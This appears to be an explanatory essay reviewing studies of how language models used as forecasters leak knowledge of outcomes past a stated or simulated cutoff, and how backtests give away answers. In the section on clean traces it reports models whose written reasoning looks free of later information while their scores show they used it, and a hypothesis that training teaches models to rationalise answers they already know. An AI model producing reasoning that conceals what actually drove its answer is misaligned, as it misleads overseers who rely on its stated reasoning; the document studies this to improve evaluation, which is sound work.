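These are round figures, chosen to be close to the study's averages. A model that always gave the actual outcome the same probability would score 0.11 if that probability were 67%, 0.17 if it were 59%, and 0.24 if it were 51%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Across the nine models, the instruction closed 48% of the gap. The "52% performance gap" in the abstract is the share of the original gap that remained, not the share of questions on which models leaked or the percentage by which their scores were inflated.

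The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The gaps of 0.010 for business and 0.111 for geopolitics were apparently measured with the instruction in place. If so, the original gaps were about 0.010 / 0.09 ≈ 0.11 and 0.111 / 0.67 ≈ 0.17, so the models had a large advantage on the earlier questions in both fields.

Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars get so much coverage that models find their outcomes harder to set aside. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a model to judge historical decisions, since people mostly ask about the famous ones. But the later geopolitical questions may also have been unusually hard. Their check on difficulty uses human forecasts for all fields combined, so it can't be used to tell whether the geopolitical questions were harder.

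The gap can show that an instruction to forget failed, but even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model had recovered the forecasts it would have made without knowing the outcomes. Take two events that did not happen, to which a model that didn't know the outcomes would have given 10% and 50%. Its Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. A model that remembers both outcomes but hedges because of the instruction might give each event 36%. Its scores also average about 0.13, although neither forecast matches the one it would have made without knowing the outcome.

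### Clean traces with leaked knowledge behind them

Li and colleagues hoped that making a model write out its reasoning would help it respect the cutoff. Without the instruction, step-by-step reasoning worsened the scores on earlier questions and improved them on later ones. They argue that a model answering directly can retrieve an outcome it remembers, and that writing out an argument disrupts this. With the instruction, reasoning made little difference, and the average gaps were slightly larger. The paper's claim that reasoning narrows the gap therefore holds only when there is no false cutoff.

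Li and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check the reasoning traces on the earlier questions for information from after the false cutoff. The table separates the three models they class as reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) from the other six. All the figures come from prompts with the false cutoff.

| Models | Gap, direct answers | Gap, step-by-step reasoning | Traces with no later information |
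|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

Almost no traces showed signs of leakage, yet both groups did better on the questions whose answers they had seen. If leakage explains the gap, most of it was not visible in the traces. A tester who rejected only the forecasts whose traces showed leakage would have accepted nearly all of them.

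The audit seems reasonably sound. People who checked 36 traces agreed with GPT-4o on cutoff violations 94% of the time. GPT-4o's own training data end in October 2023, so it may have missed some undated references to events of early 2024, but only a large number of misses would change the audit's overall finding.

The contrast between the two groups is less certain. Their shares of clean traces differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If GPT-4o checked one trace per question, it found about 7 violations in 603 traces from the reasoning models and about 22 in 1,204 from the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The grouping is also doubtful, because the "other" models include gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also among the strongest of the nine models and have probably memorized more, which may explain their larger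 gaps.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and for traces that follow instructions, so a model that already knows the answer may learn to write a respectable argument for it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The result also seems to conflict with the Tokyo Olympics question, where DeepSeek-R1's type of reasoning helped greatly. In that question, a model could remove the pandemic's effect and still have a planned date to give. When the question is whether a war will end by a certain date, the later knowledge is the answer itself, and after removing it the model still has to estimate how likely the war was to end by then.

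The published examples show how hard it is to spot leakage in a single forecast. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were rare, suggested starting with roughly 10% to 20%, and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, so the forecast scored very well. The model may have lowered its estimate because it knew the outcome, but a well-informed person in January 2023 could also have said 4%.

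Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked openly. Asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, it wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did that March, and gave a probability of 100%. On a later question, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, it reasoned that about one country signed each month. If signings occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a month is

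1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

The model put the chance of a signing at 67%, and nobody signed. The forecast may still have been good, since an event with a 67% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. Li and colleagues present it as a failure that shows what the model lacked without the leaked answer, but marking it down for this one result repeats the mistake that Baron and Hershey's students made about the surgeon.

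Other researchers still look for leakage in the text. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the developers of a forecasting system scanned its traces with a second language model. One checker wrongly flagged a passage for describing the weather in June 2025, after the March 2025 cutoff. The passage only gave the usual climate for that time of year. The developers also chose models whose stated cutoffs precede the forecast dates, so they did not rely on the scan alone.

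Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's stated reasons into separate claims. They estimate how much each claim contributed to the prediction, then calculate what share of the total came from claims about later events. This distinguishes claims that decided the prediction from those mentioned in passing, but it can't account for facts the model used without writing them down.

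### Were the later questions harder?

All of this assumes the gap comes from leakage and not from harder questions in the later set. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in three ways.

They first scored human forecasters, using only predictions made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for people.

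The paper sets this against a difference of 0.13 for the models, which seems to be the wrong figure. It uses a score of 0.11 on the earlier questions, and Li and colleagues elsewhere give 0.11 as the models' score when they were free to use what they knew. With the false cutoff, the average gap for direct answers was

(3 × 0.086 + 6 × 0.064) / 9 ≈ 0.071

That is still more than six times the human difference, so the check supports leakage, though less dramatically than the paper suggests.

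The human forecasts can't rule out that the design made the later questions harder for the model. Every question had the same false cutoff, January 1, 2023, but the earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date and the later ones more than two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have to predict much further ahead on the later questions, and would probably do worse on them even without leakage. The Metaculus forecasters didn't have this problem because they knew the news up to the day they answered. Giving each question its own false cutoff, a fixed time before it resolved, would have avoided the problem.

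For the next check, Li and colleagues used two models with different cutoffs. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's. If those questions were just hard, both models should have done poorly on them.

| Model | Last quarter of 2024 | Questions from after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.136 | 0.23 |
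| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have seen, and clearly better on those that only DeepSeek could have seen. Relative to GPT-5.1, its advantage on the 2024 questions was

(0.204 − 0.136) + (0.23 − 0.21) = 0.088

This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because both models answered the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain why their ranking reversed.

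But the comparison covers only two models, and Li and colleagues don't say how many questions it used. Their earlier and later sets both exclude questions from late 2024, so readers can't work out the number from the totals. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, an average difference of 0.068 would need about 54 questions to reach two standard errors. With 20 questions, it could well be due to chance.

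DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain. The paper gives it as December 2024 in the list of models and January 2025 in the comparison. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp on V3.1-Terminus, and a later study by Zhang and Stadie gives March 2025 as the cutoff for V3.1. A March cutoff would not harm the comparison on the 2024 questions, since they would still fall within the training period, but the training data may then include some of the questions meant to test true ignorance.

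The remaining check follows the same two models over time. If later knowledge were helping them, each should get worse at its own cutoff. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's average score rose by about 0.13 at September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at January 2025. Questions that became harder for every model at one moment would not produce jumps at two different dates.

If DeepSeek's training data ran to March, though, its jump came about two months too early. The jump may still reflect an effective cutoff before the stated one. It is also oddly large. A rise of 0.17 from 0.136 in late 2024 gives about 0.31, well above DeepSeek's average of 0.23 on the later questions. If the two analyses used the same kind of prompt, the first quarter of 2025 must have been unusually hard for DeepSeek, which is the explanation the check was meant to exclude.

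An example that Li and colleagues use to illustrate true ignorance shows how blurred a cutoff can be. The question is whether there would be a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. The ceasefire began in November 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff of January 2025, so the answer could have been in its training data. Gemini gave a probability of 45%, citing a November 25 report that a deal was close, which it should not have cited under the false cutoff. It seems to have had information about the run-up to the ceasefire but not about the ceasefire itself.

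### The same comparison on later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full two-by-two design on models released in 2026. Zhang and Stadie (2026) challenge its logic most directly in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of forecasting questions. They kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after a model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions by date and compared the two halves, measuring each forecast against the crowd's forecast on the same question.

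Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. This is more likely due to outdated background knowledge than to leakage. A model's background knowledge is more current just after its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts of later events are worse. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. Someone who compared only the two halves would have concluded that these four models were leaking.

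Gaps of this size are not far below the 0.064 and 0.086 that Li and colleagues found for direct answers, so recency could account for a good part of Li and colleagues' gaps. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If a question is about an event in December 2023, a model that knows the news from that November will forecast it better, even if it has no memory of the outcome. This is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether the model remembered the answer. But the prompt had also forbidden the model to use anything from 2023, so the November news is leakage too if the tester wants to know whether the model can reason as if it were January 2023.

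Zhang and Stadie also looked for a jump at each model's own cutoff, much as Li and colleagues had. On questions from within 90 days of each cutoff, they compared four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with two whose training data ended after those dates. None of the four showed a significant loss of advantage at its own cutoff. The changes ranged from −0.051 to +0.034, and a positive change suggests leakage. The test could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller effects. It should have detected jumps as large as the 0.13 and 0.17 that Li and colleagues reported.

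A different comparison did find a drop at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the events happened. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff, while 339 came after it.

These results suggest that sharp jumps are less general than results from two models had implied, but they don't show that newer models forget when told to. Models have read least about the last weeks before their cutoff, so leakage should be weakest there. Most of the evidence in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* concerns events from 2023 and early 2024, and many of the models it tested had many more months of text about those events to learn from. Zhang and Stadie also propose ways to estimate how much leakage has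 improved a score.

Two other studies point towards leakage. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, excludes questions that began before a model's cutoff. When models had to answer without search, excluding these questions lowered GPT-5.4's performance, because its August 2025 cutoff overlaps heavily with the test. For a Gemini model with a January 2025 cutoff, the rule removed only 12 of 120 questions and changed accuracy by less than two points. The same objection applies here, since the excluded questions may have been easier. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models told to respect a historical date still answered questions about economic data as accurately as if they were recalling the figures, but found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

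### Testing only on what the model cannot know

Li and colleagues recommend that testers stop using questions from before a model's cutoff, whatever the prompt says. Several recent projects avoid such questions, including *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which uses only questions from March 1, 2026, onwards, after the cutoff of every model it covers. Where a developer publishes no cutoff, the model's release date takes its place. *LLMLagBench* (2025) supports this for models whose weights are public, since the release date sets a firm limit on how recent their knowledge can be, but warns that the date is less reliable for models available only through their developer's service.

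Using a single starting date for all models excludes many questions that models with older cutoffs could fairly answer. *OracleProto* (2026) therefore admits a question for each model only if it comes after that model's cutoff. Even so, fewer questions qualify with every new release. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by replaying bets from Polymarket, a prediction market, with Reddit posts from before a chosen date as the only reading material. As models improve, testers can run the same procedure on newer bets. Even when the training data can't reveal the answers, search results and the choice of questions still can.

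None of this helps with judging the 1976 swine flu programme, because every current model was trained on text about what followed and there is no correct judgment to check its answer against.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether models can set knowledge aside, using a method that needs neither a clean date nor a correct answer. They asked models to rate items while playing a person who knew nothing about them. They paired each real item with a similar one they had invented, which the model could not have read about. A model that set its knowledge aside would have no reason to rate the two differently. For favourable items, the ratings persistently differed, even when the prompt explicitly said that the person did not know the item.

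A tester could do the same with decisions, for example by giving the swine flu programme a twin: a vaccination campaign in an invented country, after an outbreak at an invented army camp, with the same evidence before the officials. If a model told to judge as of spring 1976 rated the real programme lower than the twin, information in its training data about what followed would be a likely reason. The twin would be hard to write, though. Lee and colleagues make all their estimates conditional on how well the twins match, and a government's decision has many more features to match than an item in a ratings survey. The invented officials would need the same doubts, advice and pressure to act, or a difference in ratings could be reasonable. But if the match were close enough, the model might connect the twin to the 1976 programme.

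## Dated economic decisions, and what happens when the date is hidden or changed

A table of economic figures is easier to disguise than a vaccination campaign, because a tester can remove or falsify the date without changing the figures. *HindsightBench*, a July 2026 preprint by Haozhe Jia of University College Dublin, uses this method to measure how much the date alone changes a model's conclusions.

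Jia compiled 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, from January 2005 to June 2026. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, so Jia used an archive of past releases to give each snapshot only the figures published by that month. The model reads a snapshot and writes eight hypotheses about the market, each with a predicted direction. Fifteen models from seven companies did this with four versions of the prompt:

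- date shown: the figures, the date and some context that helps to identify the month
- date only: the figures and the date, without that context
- date hidden: the figures alone
- date false: the figures with a date 66 months away from the true one

### How Jia calculates the effect of a date

Jia compares 11 crisis months with 36 calm ones. The crisis months are September 2008 to February 2009, March and April 2020, and June, September and October 2022. The calm months are those of 2013, 2014 and 2017. For each version of the prompt, Jia calculates how much more often the model is pessimistic in a crisis:

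crisis gap = share of pessimistic calls in crisis months − share in calm months

A model with no memory of the period could reasonably show some gap, since economic figures tend to be worse in a crisis. Jia therefore subtracts the gap that remains when the prompt hides the date:

date effect = crisis gap with date only − crisis gap with date hidden

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had a crisis gap of −3.5 percentage points with the date hidden, so the figures alone made it slightly less pessimistic in crisis months. With the date added, the gap was 15.8 points. The date effect is therefore

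15.8 − (−3.5) = 19.3 points

With false dates, calm figures can carry a crisis date and crisis figures a calm one. Jia sorts the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, by the false dates and by the true dates:

false-date effect = crisis gap by false dates − crisis gap by true dates

If the figures made the model pessimistic, the pessimism would stay with the true crisis months and this effect would be negative. A positive effect means the pessimism moved with the date. The table gives both effects in percentage points and groups the models by generation, as Jia does.

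| Model | Generation | Date effect | False-date effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6 | 31.1 |
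| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 | not measurable |

### Newer models react to the date

The date effect was statistically significant in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Dates do not seem to make models pessimistic in general, because adding the date changed the share of pessimistic calls by at most 7.3 points in months after a model's training data ended.

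Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B shows no date effect, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, shows a clear one. Alibaba's previous model of that kind, Qwen3-30B-A3B, shows none. Companies may have changed how they train models, but Jia points out that the period covered by the training text fits the results slightly better. Every model that could recall market outcomes from May 2024 or later shows the effect, and no model whose recall stopped earlier does.

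The evidence about models from 2024 is limited. They all belong to Meta's Llama family, so the absence of an effect may reflect how Meta trained them. Jia also excluded a fourth 2024 model, Llama 3.2 3B, because only 52% of its answers were usable and the two versions of the prompt had just three crisis months in common. Its date effect over the shared months would have been 48.6 points, the largest of any model. Excluding it was reasonable, but the claim that older models lack the effect rests mainly on Llama 3.1 70B.

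The size of the date effect also depends on the numerical precision of the model's weights, which operators often lower to save memory. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions and found a date effect of 19.3 points with 8-bit weights, 17.2 with 4-bit weights, and only 5.6 with 16-bit weights, which was not statistically significant. Most of the change came from the prompts with the date hidden. The false-date effect was steadier, at 15.4 points with 16-bit weights. Differences of ten points between models in the table may therefore mean little.

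The 11 crisis months come from only three episodes, so a single unusual episode could have produced the result. Jia recalculated the effects without each episode in turn, and 57 of the 60 significant results remained significant. A smaller test on the direction of ten-year US Treasury yields, with three models and 65 dates, gave date effects of 63.2, 42.3 and 20.6 points, which suggests the effect is not limited to one market. But *HindsightBench* is a single-author preprint, and a companion paper with more of the causal analysis is not yet public. Jia has released the snapshots, the models' answers and the analysis code, so others can check the calculations.

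### Crisis dates on calm figures

Suppose a snapshot of economic data from March 2014 is labeled September 2008. The figures describe a growing economy, but most of the newer models give more pessimistic answers, as if a financial crisis were under way. They associate the date with the crisis that autumn, and this association affects their answers more than the figures do.

The models' written answers support this reading. In the most affected models, 86% to 100% of answers mentioned the year of the false date, and up to 77% referred to a recognisable event. No model mentioned the figures' real year in more than 6% of its answers. Models therefore accept a false date readily, although in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* they only partly obeyed an instruction to forget what came after a given date.

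Shifting a date by 66 months also changes the season, which could affect a forecast. Jia therefore tested a 72-month shift, which keeps the calendar month the same, and still found an effect of 16.6 points.

The models' answers seem to reflect the period's reputation more than what the market did next. US shares rose strongly in April 2020, so a model relying on the outcome should have given optimistic answers for that month. Jia therefore describes the effect as knowledge of the period, which need not include the outcome.

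Some of that knowledge would be fair to use. The bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, but a table of monthly economic figures doesn't record that. An economist at the end of that month would have known about it and been pessimistic too. The four prompts can't show whether a model that becomes more pessimistic when it reads "September 2008" is using news from the time, the later history of the crisis, or both.

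### The same figures dated 2008 and 2030

In *Fake Date Tests*, Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tried to exclude the news of the time. They gave three models the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures and asked for forecasts one year ahead. One prompt gave the real date, such as November 15, 2008. The other presented the same figures as current on February 15, 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no knowledge from after November 15, 2005, apart from the figures supplied. A model that followed this instruction should give similar forecasts for both dates.

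The test covered 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed, with the largest differences around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When the models saw these figures with their real date, they mostly treated them as the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation. All three models forecast lower interest rates, growth and inflation with the real date than with the 2030 date.

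DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible economic argument for its 2008 forecast without mentioning any events of the period. A reader would have had little reason to suspect hindsight without also seeing the forecast for 2030. Hindsight was easier to see in Qwen3's answers to a version of the test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. Forecasting from August 2008, it cited "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

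These results still don't separate hindsight from news available at the time. Kimi-K2, for example, broke the instruction by citing interest rate cuts and financial stress from before November 2008, but a forecaster that month would have known about both. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of answers for two dates and found only a few direct references to events after the forecast date, which doesn't rule out hidden leakage.

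A model might also respond to the number 2030 for an unrelated reason. To check this, the researchers set the knowledge cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had when a false date replaced the real one. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the season. The tests are good evidence that the date leads models to use forbidden knowledge, but they don't show how much of that knowledge comes from the future.

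### Asking for the outcome directly

A tester can look for knowledge of the outcome by asking for it and supplying nothing but the date. In Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the question is whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. They add two of these probabilities:

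recall = P(up) + P(down)

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up", so its recall score was almost 1. The model's training data end in December 2023, and its recall score was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 company-days in 2024.

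Some developers don't disclose these probabilities, so Jia estimates recall by asking the same question up to 20 times and counting how often the model names a direction. But a model can name a direction without knowing it. Llama 3.1 8B named one about 95% of the time, but its usual answer was right in only 50% of the months. GPT-5.5 named one almost every time and was right in every month before its cutoff. Jia treats the three smallest Llama models as guessing because their accuracy was no better than chance.

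For the other 12 models, the effective cutoff is the last month with a recall rate above 10%. Seven of these models also have a stated cutoff for comparison.

| Model | Effective cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
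| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 |

Five of the seven effective cutoffs are three to eight months earlier than the stated ones. Across all 12 models, the cutoffs range from December 2023 to October 2025, so a month well after one model's cutoff can be well before another's.

Jia's question is only about the direction of the market, so a model may still have information about an election or a bankruptcy that happened after its effective cutoff. The estimated cutoff also depends on the threshold used. Changing the threshold from 10% to 5% or 20% moved the cutoff by no more than a month for nine of the 12 models, but by up to nine months for Kimi-K2.6.

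### Remembering an outcome without using it

A model can recall an outcome when asked and still leave it out of a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan express this as

forecast = best estimate from the text + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the text. L measures how well the model remembers the outcome, and γ measures how much it uses that memory. Both range from 0 to 1. Under this formula, the average squared error is multiplied by (1 − γL)². If the model remembers an outcome perfectly, the error falls to a quarter of its original size when γ is 0.5 and doesn't change when γ is 0.

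In a test for this use of memory, Llama 3.3 70B rated 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. A rating one step better was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. The ratings were therefore more informative on days whose outcomes the model remembered.

Memory is a plausible cause, but days with large price movements are also more memorable. On such days, the same headline rating may go with a larger return even if the model remembers nothing. In the 2024 data, the extra accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Gao, Jiang and Yan take this as confirmation that memory is the cause, but the recall scores for 2024 were all so close to 0 that the test could hardly have found a relationship.

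*HindsightBench* found no date effect in the market calls of two models that could recall past market moves. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B named a market direction for most past months and were right in about two-thirds of them. In the four models Jia examined month by month, good recall alone did not make the calls more pessimistic. Pessimism increased mainly in months that combined recall with a crisis.

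Stored knowledge can even make a model's judgments worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate headlines with the company names intact or replaced. In the period covered by its training data, trading on the ratings worked better with the names replaced, especially for large companies. They concluded that general knowledge of a company interfered with the model's assessment of the news, and that this hurt performance more than any memory of the outcome helped. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the result shows why a tester can't detect leakage just by looking for unusually accurate answers.

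### What hiding names and dates can do

Hiding the date works best when little else in the data identifies the case. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models trade Chinese shares using only past prices, trading volumes and measures derived from them. One set of prompts replaced the shares' identifying codes and the dates. Ten leading models then tried to identify the share and the date. No model both included the right share in its five guesses and dated the data to within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases.

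Hiding the codes changed how the models reasoned. With a real code visible, one model recommended buying a share as a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have learned from the price data. Given the same numbers without the codes, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. Trading results changed much less. When the model could research freely, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates visible and −1.83% with both hidden.

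Economic figures are harder to anonymise. When Jia showed models the snapshots without dates and asked for the date, GPT-5.5 named the right year for every month before its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek v4-flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right year at least 95% of the time, but Qwen3.6-27B did so only 9% of the time. If a model can work out the date, hiding it removes little information, and the crisis gap with the date hidden may already reflect what the model remembers. If so, the date effect understates how much that memory matters.

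Removing only the date can also leave other clues. For most models, the additional context in the date-shown prompts made little difference once they had the date. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, as adding the date raised its crisis gap by 14.4 points and adding the context raised it by another 19.4, or 57% of the combined increase.

News stories reveal even more. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed company names, people, dates and price movements from news about large US companies, then asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of 400 cases, and an open model called Laya in 32%. Guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets was right in 28%. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, also found that models reconstruct hidden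 names and dates from very little context.

A model can recognise a company without remembering how its shares moved. Restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the model that recognised companies most often. Laya, which barely recognised any, showed the same pattern as the commercial models, predicting overnight price movements but not those after the market opened. Dehkordi and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition did not drive the predictions, but acknowledge that it does not test memory directly.

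Hiding details also removes information that a fair judge needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 redundancies. The cuts may signal collapse at a struggling retailer but discipline at a profitable technology company. Without the name and the number, the two announcements read the same.

One study measured how much accuracy is lost by anonymising text, using company earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, when the model could not have learned the outcomes. The model predicted credit rating downgrades better from the original transcripts than from the anonymised ones. Removing numbers and the names of companies and people caused most of the loss. More than half of the loss came from passages that the model still cited as evidence but interpreted differently after anonymisation. A tester who sees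 accuracy fall after hiding names therefore can't assume that the drop came from removing leakage.

### From market forecasts to verdicts on decisions

None of these experiments asked a model to rate a decision. Jia's models predicted markets, and it isn't clear how a more pessimistic forecast would affect a model's rating of a decision. A model that associates a date with disaster might judge officials more harshly for doing nothing and more kindly for taking drastic action.

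A tester could find out by adapting the four prompts. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman failed, the US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at 2%, then cut it three weeks later. A model could rate the decision to wait with the date shown, hidden or replaced. If it rated the decision lower with the real date, it might be using its knowledge of how the crisis unfolded, or only of Lehman's failure, which the officials also knew about. Every version of the prompt could describe the failure, so that the model had that information even without the date. But any capable model would then recognise the month, so hiding the date would achieve very little.

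## How forecasting backtests give away the answers

A backtest can give a model the answer even when the event happened too late to be in its training data, because the tester chose the questions after the event and the model may be able to search the web. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) described the main leaks of this kind in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and found examples in published tests.

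### Questions with only one checkable answer

If a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, you can safely say yes. Nobody in 2035 could know yet that the answer was no.

Some backtest questions give away their answers. In 2021, it made sense to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might reuse the question because the answer is known by then. But she would have turned 100 in April 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025. A model that knows when the test takes place can therefore answer "no" with certainty, without knowing anything about her health.

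Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, a well-known 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues. The study used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". A forecaster who gave the war a 40% chance would have a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, while one who noticed the dates would answer 100% and score 0. At least 3.8% of the study's questions had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

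These percentages count opportunities to cheat, and nobody has shown that the models took them. The possible effect is easy to estimate, though. If the shortcut improved the score on 3.8% of questions from 0.25 to 0, the overall average would improve by

0.038 × 0.25 ≈ 0.010

Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, so without the shortcut the gap of 0.030 might have been about 0.040.

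A tester can prevent this leak by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. This removes most long-range questions, so the backtest mainly measures short-range forecasting.

### Questions written from later news

Forecasting sites have too few good questions, so some researchers have language models write new ones from news articles. The Daily Oracle dataset adds questions this way every day. One of its questions is whether a body would turn up in a bin on the 20400 block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Another is whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to 133,500 cases. Nobody would have asked either question beforehand, so the details suggest that the answer is yes.

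A calculation shows how much a question's existence can reveal. Suppose that an event of some kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The question writer asks about every such event that happens, and about one in 1,000 of those that don't. Then

P(yes, given that someone asked) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

If half the questions in a backtest are about events that happened, a forecaster who correctly estimates the risk of each event at 0.1% will look badly wrong half the time, while one who knows how the questions were created will answer 50%.

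Paleka and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. They trained it on earlier questions and had it answer later ones without any articles. On Daily Oracle it reached about 80% accuracy. They describe these questions as yes-or-no in the main text but as having four options in the appendix, in which case guessing would get 25%. When they generated four-option questions themselves with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa's accuracy was still 55%. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was only 55% for those from Metaculus and 59% for those from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

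Most of DeBERTa's success on Daily Oracle probably comes from the way the questions were written, since a model this weak is unlikely to have been forecasting the news. It may also have learned some legitimate patterns, such as which kinds of announced events usually go ahead.

Question writers can add altered versions of their questions whose answer is "no", as Daily Oracle's do. This balances the answers, but the questions are still strangely specific, and those the news never prompted are still missing. For example, if a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a question writer relying on the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been $0.

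### Pages that changed after the search date

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, the tester usually limits the search to pages published before a certain date, but search engines often get a page's date wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only results from January to September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize.

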